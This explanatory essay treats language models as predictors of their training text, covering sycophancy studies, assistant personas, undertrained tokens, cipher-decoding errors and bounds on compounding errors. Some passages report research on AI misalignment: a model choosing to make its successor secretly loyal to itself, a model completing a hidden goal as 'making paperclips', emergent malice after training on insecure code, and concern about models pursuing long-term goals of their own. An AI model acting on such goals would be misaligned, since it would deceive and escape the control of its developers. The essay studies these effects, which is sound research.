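For the early crawl, the ideal prediction assigns 42% to the further question, 32% to the forum reply and 26% to the helpful answer. For the later crawl, it assigns 84% to the helpful answer. A base model that predicted the early crawl perfectly would therefore give the gardener the forum reply about a third of the time. It would not be following a proxy, and training it on more pages from the same crawl would not change its predictions.

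The other standards of correctness can give different results. If a fixed camera continues into the later crawl, it may favour the helpful answer. A general inductor may also favour that answer, because somebody could be using a language model to get replies. The simplest theory of the early crawl might treat "Human" and "Assistant" as two more usernames, in which case the forum reply does well. The gardener wants the helpful answer, or the further question if the remedy depends on which leaves are yellow.

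### The prompted assistant of 2021

One way to get a helpful answer from a base model is to make the prompt less ambiguous. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2021 by putting fourteen conversations before the user's question, each showing a helpful assistant. They did not change the model's weights.

The examples are evidence about the kind of document they appear in. Suppose each is only twice as likely on a page with a consistently helpful assistant as on any other page with this layout. If the examples are independent evidence, all 14 together multiply the odds of a helpful assistant by 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

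The example conversations in a prompt are evidence only about what they show. Fourteen polite conversations could leave open whether the assistant has a favourite film, how it responds to insults and what it would do if someone tried to switch it off. The model still has to predict a reply when a user raises these subjects.

### The underspecified character

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this openness has shaped AI assistants ever since. Developers asked models to predict a character with no precedent in the training text, and described it with a few traits such as "helpful" and "harmless". In a reply to readers, the blogger attributed most of the familiar assistant's qualities either to early human choices or to models filling in details nobody had specified.

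A reader of *the void* offered a comparison to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You know about its planet, its evolution and some things xyzzys commonly say, but your co-writer asks about its favourite video games. You make something up, and the character has to be consistent with it from then on.

In nostalgebraist's view, telling the character that it is a language model makes matters worse. The model then has to predict what a next-token predictor would say about itself, but what such a predictor says depends on the prediction the model is making. Many different answers would be consistent with the description.

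*LLMs roleplay characters* similarly complains that most of the large companies decided the assistant should be cheerful, helpful and truthful, but left the base model to infer what kind of person behaves like that.

Marks and colleagues give examples of where the missing details may come from. When they began Claude Opus 4's reply with an unfinished thought about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the thought with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover, and they consider it extremely implausible that any part of the assistant's training encouraged it. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The paperclip goal probably comes from writing about AI, and the clothes from writing about people. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so that training evidently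 had not supplied every detail.

### Flattery in base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that Anthropic's larger models strongly favoured answers that matched a user's opinion, even before any training on human preferences. The prompts introduced a user with a stated opinion and then asked a question with two possible answers. In one, a researcher called Alice says that progress in her field has been remarkable, and asks whether the assistant agrees that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track. If the text leaves the assistant's opinions open, a base model should have little basis for predicting whether the assistant will agree with the user.

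This puzzled nostalgebraist, who wondered how a base model could know that the assistant would agree. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger asked OpenAI's models the questions about language research. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two other models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic.

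Readers and one of the 2022 paper's authors then tried to explain the difference:

- **Scoring.** The author pointed out that the paper counted how often the flattering answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gave the flattering answer 55% on every question would score 100% by the first method and 55% by the second. But when nostalgebraist switched to the first method, the results hardly changed.
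- **Wording.** The original prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding this raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%.
- **Earlier tuning.** Anthropic's supposed base model might already have trained to imitate the assistant in the fourteen-conversation prompt. However, nostalgebraist had previously asked Perez about this, and the reader who suggested it found the result "pretty odd" after seeing the answer.

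The remaining possibility is that the companies trained their models on different text. Another reader noted that people agree with each other a lot on some websites and argue on others. If the training texts differed in this way, each model could be predicting its own corpus well. We can't call either result a prediction error without knowing how often similar exchanges in that model's corpus end in agreement. A score near 50% doesn't prove good calibration either, because a model that couldn't follow the question would also score near 50%, though it's hard to believe that GPT-4 couldn't follow it.

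Even a perfect predictor of its corpus could flatter a user who wanted an honest second opinion.

### Writing about AI as training text

Repeating the comparison on newer base models would not settle the matter. A commenter on *the void* warned that differences between base and tuned models are hard to interpret once the training text includes material from after about late 2023. By then people had posted many chatbot transcripts, along with news stories, complaints and research papers about chatbots.

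The chat format is less strange to a model trained on this text. Given the text's actual sources, the ideal prediction is now roughly what earlier assistants would say, including their mannerisms and mistakes. Commentary can matter too, because a model can use a description of a character to predict what that character would say. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training had included no examples of such responses.

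Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI has such an effect on a larger scale. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. The first model was trained on this text unchanged. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about malevolent non-human characters, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the web text. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

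The test questions gave the model a dilemma and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind per question, but did not cover the second set.

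| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the textbook questions is the most persuasive result, since the model had seen no documents written for them. The evidence that stories about bad AI do harm is weaker. Extra such documents raised the score by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Random guessing would give 50%. The error bars cover eight ways of wording and ordering each question, but not repeated pretraining runs. Other studies have found that a new run can change a model's behaviour on unusual prompts.

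Every question also has the same simple multiple-choice format, and the training text included a billion tokens of such questions to familiarise the models with it. The answers therefore show which action a model predicts an "AI assistant" would choose, which may differ from what the model would do over a long task.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the one trained with extra documents about aligned AI did so on 9%. But the model trained on more text about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

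Hubinger, who commented on *the void* as evhub, expected later training to overwhelm such effects. His toy model has only two characters, one good and one bad. Discussion of AI risk in the corpus might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while assistant training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Another commenter replied that many characters behave well throughout assistant training, including some deceptive ones. Assistant training can't shift the odds between characters that behave identically in all of its examples, so a two-bit shift from the corpus could still matter.

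The gap between 34% and 9% after identical training supports the reply, at least for models of this size. Their assistant training was fairly modest, with about 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but Hubinger's argument was about the much heavier training he expected in future.

### Does assistant training leave a predictor?

Assistant training may do little more than teach the model which character to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* said in 2023 that "GPT can only simulate." On this view, punishing a model for simulating bad characters makes it simulate good ones, and eventually only the assistant.

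Marks and colleagues describe a strict form of the idea, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. A base model that reads a prompt x implicitly weighs hypotheses h about its context, such as what sort of author wrote it. Each training example pairs a prompt x_i with a desired reply y_i, and raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted that reply. In symbols, with D for all the examples:

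P(h | x, D) ∝ P(h | x) · Π_i p(y_i | x_i, h)

p_tuned(y | x) = Σ_h P(h | x, D) · p(y | x, h)

Training changes how much weight each hypothesis gets, but not what any hypothesis predicts. The fourteen-conversation prompt has the same effect without changing the network.

This view explains why models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can start to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on these examples leads the model to give malicious characters more weight. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change in behaviour doesn't appear.

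Base models also seem to contain much of what an assistant needs. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) gave base models example answers and rough hints about what a reply should contain. The base models' replies were as similar to tuned models' replies as the tuned models' replies were to each other. The hints contributed to this similarity, so the result doesn't show that a base model would choose the same content unaided. Research on Anthropic's *assistant axis* found that a direction in models' internal activations associated with the assistant looks very similar before and after assistant training. In base models, this direction is linked to therapists, consultants and coaches.

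Training on human preferences seems to do more than reweight a model's hypotheses about who is speaking in a chat, since that alone should barely affect its predictions about a news story. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained on human preferences. The tuned models were worse at predicting web pages, encyclopedia articles, new BBC stories and existing chat datasets, including some used to train assistants. Training both kinds of model further on each collection didn't close the gap, though longer retraining might have.

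This is good evidence that tuning changed more than the choice of speaker in a chat. The models may still have retained some of what they had learned about ordinary text, since misplaced confidence alone can raise log loss a great deal. The retraining was a suggestive but inconclusive test of what remained in the weights.

The tuned models were much more confident than the base models when continuing their own text, giving their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7. Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's replies on average. They suggest that these repeated passages act as an outline that helps the model write a long, coherent answer. They argue that an agent has to make its own future predictable, whereas a predictor of other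 people's text has to preserve the uncertainty in that text.

Tuned models repeat themselves more than selecting good answers alone would explain. Suppose a base model gives two equally good opening sentences 30% each and spreads the other 40% over bad ones. Selecting only good openings would give the two sentences 50% each, but a tuned model might give one of them 90%. The strict view could still account for this by positing an author who nearly always opens that way, so the view is hard to refute with samples of chat alone. Lake and colleagues also attribute most of the apparent loss of variety to useful changes in which tuned models drop irrelevant material and combine information from several base-model answers into one longer reply.

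Tests outside the chat format give stronger evidence. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the heading and first step of a document on making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it. The model always changed the subject. A pure predictor would have continued the document, so the result suggests that the assistant's preferences affect text in other voices. The coin-flip experiment described earlier gives similar evidence. Marks and colleagues also cite work that found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, exist only after assistant training. Many of these features relate to refusals or the chat format.

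They therefore reject the strict view but keep a weaker one, the persona selection model. In this model, assistant training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already simulate, and that character's traits largely explain the assistant's behaviour. In their "operating system" version, training can also make some changes outside the character, such as adding a filter on certain content or causing traits to leak into other voices. This version fits the anthrax result but makes the theory harder to test, since almost any departure from prediction might count as a leak.

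How well the theory holds may depend on how much reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the results of its own outputs) developers use. Hubinger and colleagues worried in 2023 that this training could repurpose the mechanisms a model uses to predict people's long-term plans, leading the model to pursue long-term goals of its own. Marks and colleagues expect that much more assistant training could add behaviour that doesn't come from any simulated character. They had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression, not a measurement.

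## Prompts about unfamiliar subjects and in unfamiliar symbols

Many chat prompts have several acceptable replies, but a request to decode a cipher or count the letters in a list has only one correct answer, however rarely anyone has written it. A model's errors on such prompts are easy to spot but harder to explain. The model may be following a proxy, or it may lack the skill and be making its best guess.

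### Tokens that the training text left out

In the extreme case, the unfamiliar part of a prompt is a single token from the model's own vocabulary. The vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, a separate program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller collection of text. The standard method starts with single bytes, merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If the model then trains on different text, some tokens may rarely appear in it.

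In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some of these tokens to their origins. GPT-2's vocabulary contains usernames and pieces of usernames. Several Swiss German words entered the vocabulary of a code-writing model from a single list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Other tokens are left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones. For example, "TheNitrome" was an intermediate step in building "TheNitromeFan" and stayed in the vocabulary, although the tokenizer normally uses the longer token.

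Most models store two vectors for each token. The output vector u_v determines how probable token v is as the next token:

q(v|s) ∝ exp(u_v · h(s))

Here h(s) is the network's internal summary of the prefix s. When a token other than v comes next, the gradient of the log loss with respect to u_v is q(v|s) · h(s), so the training step makes v a little less probable after similar prefixes. For unused tokens, this happens at every position in the corpus, which pushes their vectors in much the same direction.

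If a token never appears in the training text, the input vector that represents it when the model reads it gets no gradient. Only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, can change the vector, and some developers apply it to these vectors while others don't. More training on the same text therefore leaves the vector where it started or moves it towards zero. The model learns to predict, accurately, that the token won't appear, but it doesn't learn how to read it.

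Land and Bartolo used these traces to search 24 openly released models. In each model, they tested the 2% of tokens whose vectors looked least trained, using repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next. They counted a token as undertrained if its probability never reached 1%. Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

| Model | Tokenizer | Undertrained tokens, out of about 1,000 candidates |
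|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The same tokenizer, but different training text | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's tokenizer, but different training text | 200 |

A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model seems to be a main cause of undertrained tokens, along with a large vocabulary. One version of Qwen1.5, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, had 2,450 undertrained ones.

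OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. They either replaced the token with something else and failed to distinguish the replacement from the original, or started repeating themselves. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own bad tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements, so replacing a tokenizer can remove one set of failures and introduce another.

These models can repeat ordinary strings, so they don't lack the general skill of copying. They lack information about one symbol, and we don't need a proxy to explain the failure. (Meaningless strings that researchers find by optimisation are a different problem, because every token in them may be well trained.)

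### Ordinary words in unexpected places

A familiar word can also be unexpected. *The New York Times* once printed "The pandemic won't end children can" on its homepage, with a word missing. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied what language models predict after such a prefix. They started with two simple hypotheses. The model might follow only the last word, w, or it might ignore that word and use only the earlier text, G:

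p_local(x) = p(x | w)

p_global(x) = Σ_v p(v | G) · p(x | G, v)

The second formula averages over every word v that could have stood in the last position.

They also tried two ways of mixing these predictions. A linear mixture averages them, so it favours words that suit either the last word or the earlier text. A log-linear mixture raises each prediction to a power, multiplies them and rescales the result, so it favours words that suit both. Suppose the local prediction gives three words 70%, 5% and 25%, and the global prediction gives them 5%, 70% and 25%. With equal weights, the linear mixture gives 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, while the log-linear mixture gives about 30%, 30% and 40%.

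Bau and Andreas trained small transformers and recurrent networks on English, Finnish, Mandarin and some artificial languages. In the natural languages, they cut a sentence short and added a common word to which the model gave a low probability there. In the artificial languages, they could add a symbol with a probability of exactly zero.

The log-linear mixture usually matched the models' predictions best, slightly better than the linear one. In several cases it predicted them almost as well as a second model trained on the same data. The mixtures had an advantage because the researchers chose their weights to fit the test prompts. Of the two simple hypotheses, the local one did better for English and the artificial languages, and the global one for Finnish and Mandarin. Differences in word order and grammar did not clearly explain this.

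They also proved a rough version of the result for a much simpler model, which has separate weights for the last word, the earlier text and each combination of the two. Training never adjusts the weights for a combination that doesn't occur in the training text, and a penalty on large weights keeps them at zero. For such a combination, the model just adds the scores for the last word and the earlier text, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

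In the artificial languages, the training distribution doesn't define a correct prediction after the impossible symbol. Models can therefore make regular predictions even where the training text doesn't determine them, but the results don't show either a proxy or a lack of skill.

English is different, because people do make misprints. A good predictor would average its predictions over the possibilities that the last word was wrong or that some earlier words were missing. The result would be more like the linear mixture, with weights that varied from prompt to prompt. The small advantage of the log-linear mixture is at most a hint that the models combined cues without inferring what had gone wrong. The models were also tiny, and the English ones were trained on only 20,000 sentences.

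### Correct answers that are improbable as text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks where the probability of the answer should make no difference. One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words. The same letter-by-letter procedure decodes all three versions of a sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

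The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. The figures for counting come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which discusses the same work.

| Task | More probable answer | Less probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (the answer is 30) | 17% (the answer is 29) |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

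P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer)

If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would make no difference. But suppose the model is unsure of some letters, so that the first factor is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for a near miss. If the near miss is 100 times as probable as the right answer when each is considered simply as text, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the near miss gets about 92% of the probability. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does.

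Some of the errors are mostly fluent English with little connection to the cipher. For example, GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right number of letters, but the rest don't match the cipher.

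These failures mainly reflect a lack of skill. When a model can't read a cipher reliably, guessing a probable sentence is a good way to lower its loss on web text, so the guess isn't evidence of a proxy. The high scores may also overstate what the model can do. A model that answered "30" for every list of about thirty letters, without counting, would score 100% when the answer was 30 and 0% when it was 29.

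A proxy is more plausible where the models did worse on rare versions of a task. Rot-13, which people use to hide spoilers in online forums, is about 60 times as common on the internet as a cipher with a shift of two, and both GPT models decoded it much more accurately. A fixed table of letter pairs for rot-13 would work on most of the ciphers in the training text but fail on the others, which a general rule for shifting letters would also decode.

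But a lower score on a rare version of a task doesn't prove that a model used the common rule. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, would have given 622.4. GPT-4 seems to have tried the right calculation and made a mistake.

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies of models without task-specific training, describes many weaknesses as patterns in text that a model applies too widely or too narrowly. Guessing "30" for a list of 29 letters would be an example of applying a pattern too widely, and a table that works only for rot-13 would be an example of applying one too narrowly.

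### Models that reason before answering

The early figures came from models that had to answer straight away. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

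On rare versions of tasks, o1 improved much more. It did about as well on them as on the common versions, though this may have been because the tests were too easy. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was improbable.

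o1 could form acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the first letter, but it needed far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. Tasks can therefore differ in difficulty even when accuracy is nearly equal. Since o1 could apply the unfamiliar rules, its remaining errors look more like mistakes in applying them than the result of using a proxy instead.

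Better instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for writing instructions, using models including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Accuracy on shift ciphers rose most for uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter moves past the end of the alphabet. If a model can decode a cipher after such a reminder, it already had at least part of the skill.

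All of these models are now old, and newer ones can find correct answers that nobody has written before. OpenAI reports that once it upgraded to a model with a log loss of about 0.76 on its internal code, the model began to resolve open problems in mathematics. A new proof is improbable as a complete text, but a model can reach it through steps that are each fairly probable given the previous ones. A model can't reach a shuffled sentence this way, because each word does little to predict the next, so the proofs don't show that the effect of answer probability has disappeared. For ciphers, McCoy and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy in 2024, which is to have the model write a short program and run it.

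### Prediction on private code

Log loss on text from outside the web provides broader evidence that models' predictive ability carries over to unfamiliar text. OpenAI measured this loss on its own code for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

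If the figures use natural logarithms, the total fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 means that the newer model gives the actual next token about 26% more probability, as a geometric mean. A model that had learned only the patterns of particular web pages would be unlikely to improve this much on private code.

However, the later models may also have trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's. The company warns that GPT-2's and GPT-3's results on code are a poor guide to their general ability because of what they trained on. The blogger thezvi noted a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi also noted that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

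The curve also does not reflect some of the progress on unfamiliar tasks. As thezvi points out, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models gained most of their new abilities from training after pretraining. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering this loss. The results therefore show that average prediction improved on one kind of text the models had not seen. They do not show that a model relied on a proxy or lacked skill on any particular prompt.

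### A model from 1930

A model trained only on old text can be tested on a much larger change of subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They measured its loss in bits per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Measuring loss per byte instead of per token makes the result less dependent on how the tokenizer splits the text.

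The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Even an ideal forecaster in 1930 could not have known what would happen decades later, so higher loss on later events isn't evidence of a proxy or a lack of skill. To show that the model predicted worse than it could have, we would have to know how well someone could have predicted the events from the information available in 1930. The levelling off suggests that part of what the model learned about English and events still applied to much later descriptions.

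Some text from after 1930 also got into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* mentions leaked information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. These leaks may have made the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model, which would partly explain why the loss peaked later.

When someone asked the chat version of talkie about 2026, it described steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. Ocean liners already crossed the Atlantic in under a week by 1930, so this wasn't a good forecast even from the model's own time. It reads more like a prediction from an older book. If it came from one, the model may have predicted its sources well while failing to give the user a forecast. The news page dated 2060 has the same ambiguity, and we can't tell from a single answer whether the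 model was capable of a better forecast.

Programming gives a clearer result, because a program either works or doesn't. Levine and colleagues showed their models a few Python functions as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian article about the project, talkie solved only simple problems, either by writing one-line programs or by making small changes to the examples. A model with the same architecture and modern training data also did better on standard tests, even after allowing for questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and work with numbers.

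Talkie's poor programming reflects a lack of skill, as we would expect from a model whose training text predates digital computers. But the date of the text may not explain the whole difference on the other tests, because nearly all of the text came from scans of printed pages. In controlled experiments that The Decoder describes, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of such pages reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

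## Self-generated text and the growth of errors

Even an ordinary prompt can lead a model into unfamiliar text, because the model soon has to continue its own writing. By the end of a 500-word answer to a prompt of a few lines, most of the model's input is text it generated, whereas in pretraining every prefix came from the corpus. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) defines as the difference between conditioning on true tokens in training and on generated tokens in use.

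The formula for excess loss weights each prefix s by P(s), its probability in the pretraining distribution. When the model is generating text, the weight is instead the probability that its own writing leads to s. Suppose a garbled line of algebra appears in one in a billion prefixes on the web but one in a thousand in the model's answers. Training would then put almost no weight on a situation that users often see.

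*DistillLens* (2026) measures the cost with a method adapted from Arora and colleagues. It adds up the KL divergence over a text of l tokens that the model wrote itself, and subtracts what the same model would lose over l tokens after correct prefixes:

excess error = Σ_t E_{s∼q}[KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s))] − l · (average KL divergence after prefixes from p)

In the first term, s is the model's own text up to token t. The method needs the correct probabilities p after any text the model might write. When a small model learns to copy a larger one, the larger model provides these probabilities, but nobody has them for web text.

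Reports differ on the size of the effect. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that it grew with length in a model that handles images and text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found a considerable effect for audio but cited evidence that it may matter little for text.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest

If each token is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a 1% error rate over 200 tokens, which leaves a 13% chance of an answer without mistakes. This formula is the basis of a familiar argument that long answers must fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the argument to Yann LeCun and objects to its assumption that errors are independent.

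The calculation doesn't involve exposure bias, because an answer without mistakes contains only correct prefixes and so doesn't depend on how the model behaves after a mistake. To find out whether errors compound, we need to know how much the first mistake damages the rest of the text.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this question for programs that learn to act by copying an expert, for example by steering a car in a racing game. Writing fits the same description if each token is an action and the text so far is the situation. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability e in the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

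program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²e

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* explains where the square comes from. Suppose a learner goes wrong at step t with probability e_t and is lost from then on, which costs it T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is at most

T·e₁ + (T − 1)·e₂ + … + e_T ≤ T²e

where e is the average of the e_t. There are T chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil nearly T steps. The total cost can't exceed T, so the quadratic growth slows once T approaches 1/e.

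Some tasks really do behave like this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2

We can get this formula from a simple task. The prompt is a single bit, and the correct continuation repeats it T times. A model copies the previous bit, but with probability e it slips and writes the opposite one. After a slip, it copies the wrong bit until another slip restores the correct one. Here are the expected numbers of mistakes when e is one in a thousand.

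| Length T | Given the correct bits so far | Copying its own last bit | Lost for good after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 9,001 |

From 10 to 100 bits, the length grows tenfold and the number of mistakes by a factor of nearly 90.

Suppose a second model copies the first bit instead of the last, with the same rate of slips. Each slip causes only one mistake, so this model makes one mistake in 1,000 bits, while the other makes 284. On correct strings the two rules give identical predictions, so their log loss on those strings is the same. "Copy the last bit" is a proxy for "copy the first bit", and the model's own slips are enough to make the two rules' predictions differ.

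Ross and colleagues also proved a bound for mistakes that an expert could recover from:

program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u·T·e′

Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound isn't necessarily linear in T, because e′ is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. In the 1,000-bit task, e′ is 0.001 for the model that copies the first bit and 0.284 for the one that copies the last. So even when a mistake can be repaired, the model must have learned how to repair it, and tests on correct text don't measure that.

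### Why training with log loss can avoid the growth

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. But a longer text can reduce the error rate left after training, because it also contains more evidence about the model's errors.

In the copying task, n training strings of length T contain nT bits and no slips. A model with slip rate e gives the whole collection a probability of (1 − e)^(nT), so log loss heavily penalizes any model whose e is much above 1/(nT). A model with e near 1/(nT) has a chance of about T × 1/(nT) = 1/n of slipping at least once in a new string of length T, and this chance does not depend on T.

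*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a general result of this kind that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. The result depends on the fact that the log losses of a text's tokens add up to the negative log probability the model assigns to the whole text. A developer who minimises next-token log loss therefore also chooses the model that makes the complete training texts most probable.

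The result measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over complete texts, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they have no text in common:

D²(p, q) = Σ_y (√p(y) − √q(y))²

Suppose a developer chooses from N candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and trains on n independent texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model q satisfies

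D²(p, q) ≤ 2·log(N/δ)/n

For example, with a million candidates, a million texts and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.000037, so D is at most 0.006. If we score each finished text from 0 to 1 by any standard, the model's average score is at most 0.006 below the true source's. T doesn't appear in the bound, so the same limit holds for texts of 100 tokens or 10,000.

Foster and colleagues' result differs from Ross and Bagnell's partly because it gives the whole text a single score, while Ross and Bagnell count mistakes, and one ruined text of 10,000 tokens can contain thousands of them. Even with the same units, an error rate that stays fixed as texts get longer would do more damage to longer texts. Foster and colleagues found that enough training eliminates such an error rate, provided that a correct model is available.

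The bound can also depend on length through N, since log N would grow with T if a model had separate parameters for each position in the text. Language models avoid this by using the same parameters at every position, but they have a great many of them. Counted crudely, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters is one of 2^(16 billion) candidates, and the bound would require more than 2 × 10¹⁴ texts to bring D² down to 10⁻⁴. The result explains why errors needn't compound, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how good a particular language model is.

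### When no available model is exactly right

The proviso that a correct model is available matters more. No network of limited size is likely to match the distribution of all web text exactly. Suppose that the best model a developer could choose has a squared distance of ε² from the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training with log loss, even on unlimited data, can end up with a model whose squared distance is of order

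min(1, ε²T)

If ε² is 10⁻⁴, this is about 0.01 for texts of 100 tokens. For texts of 10,000 tokens it is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁴ = 1, which is close to the largest possible distance. The best model would lose at most about 0.01 in average score, but the model training picked would have no meaningful guarantee.

Selecting models by log loss can miss a much better one. In an invented example, texts are 10,000 tokens long, and one text in 20,000 is of a rare kind.

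| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss per token, ordinary texts | 0 | 0.00005 nats |
| Extra loss per token, rare texts | 2 nats | 0 |
| Average extra loss per text | 1 nat | 0.5 nats |
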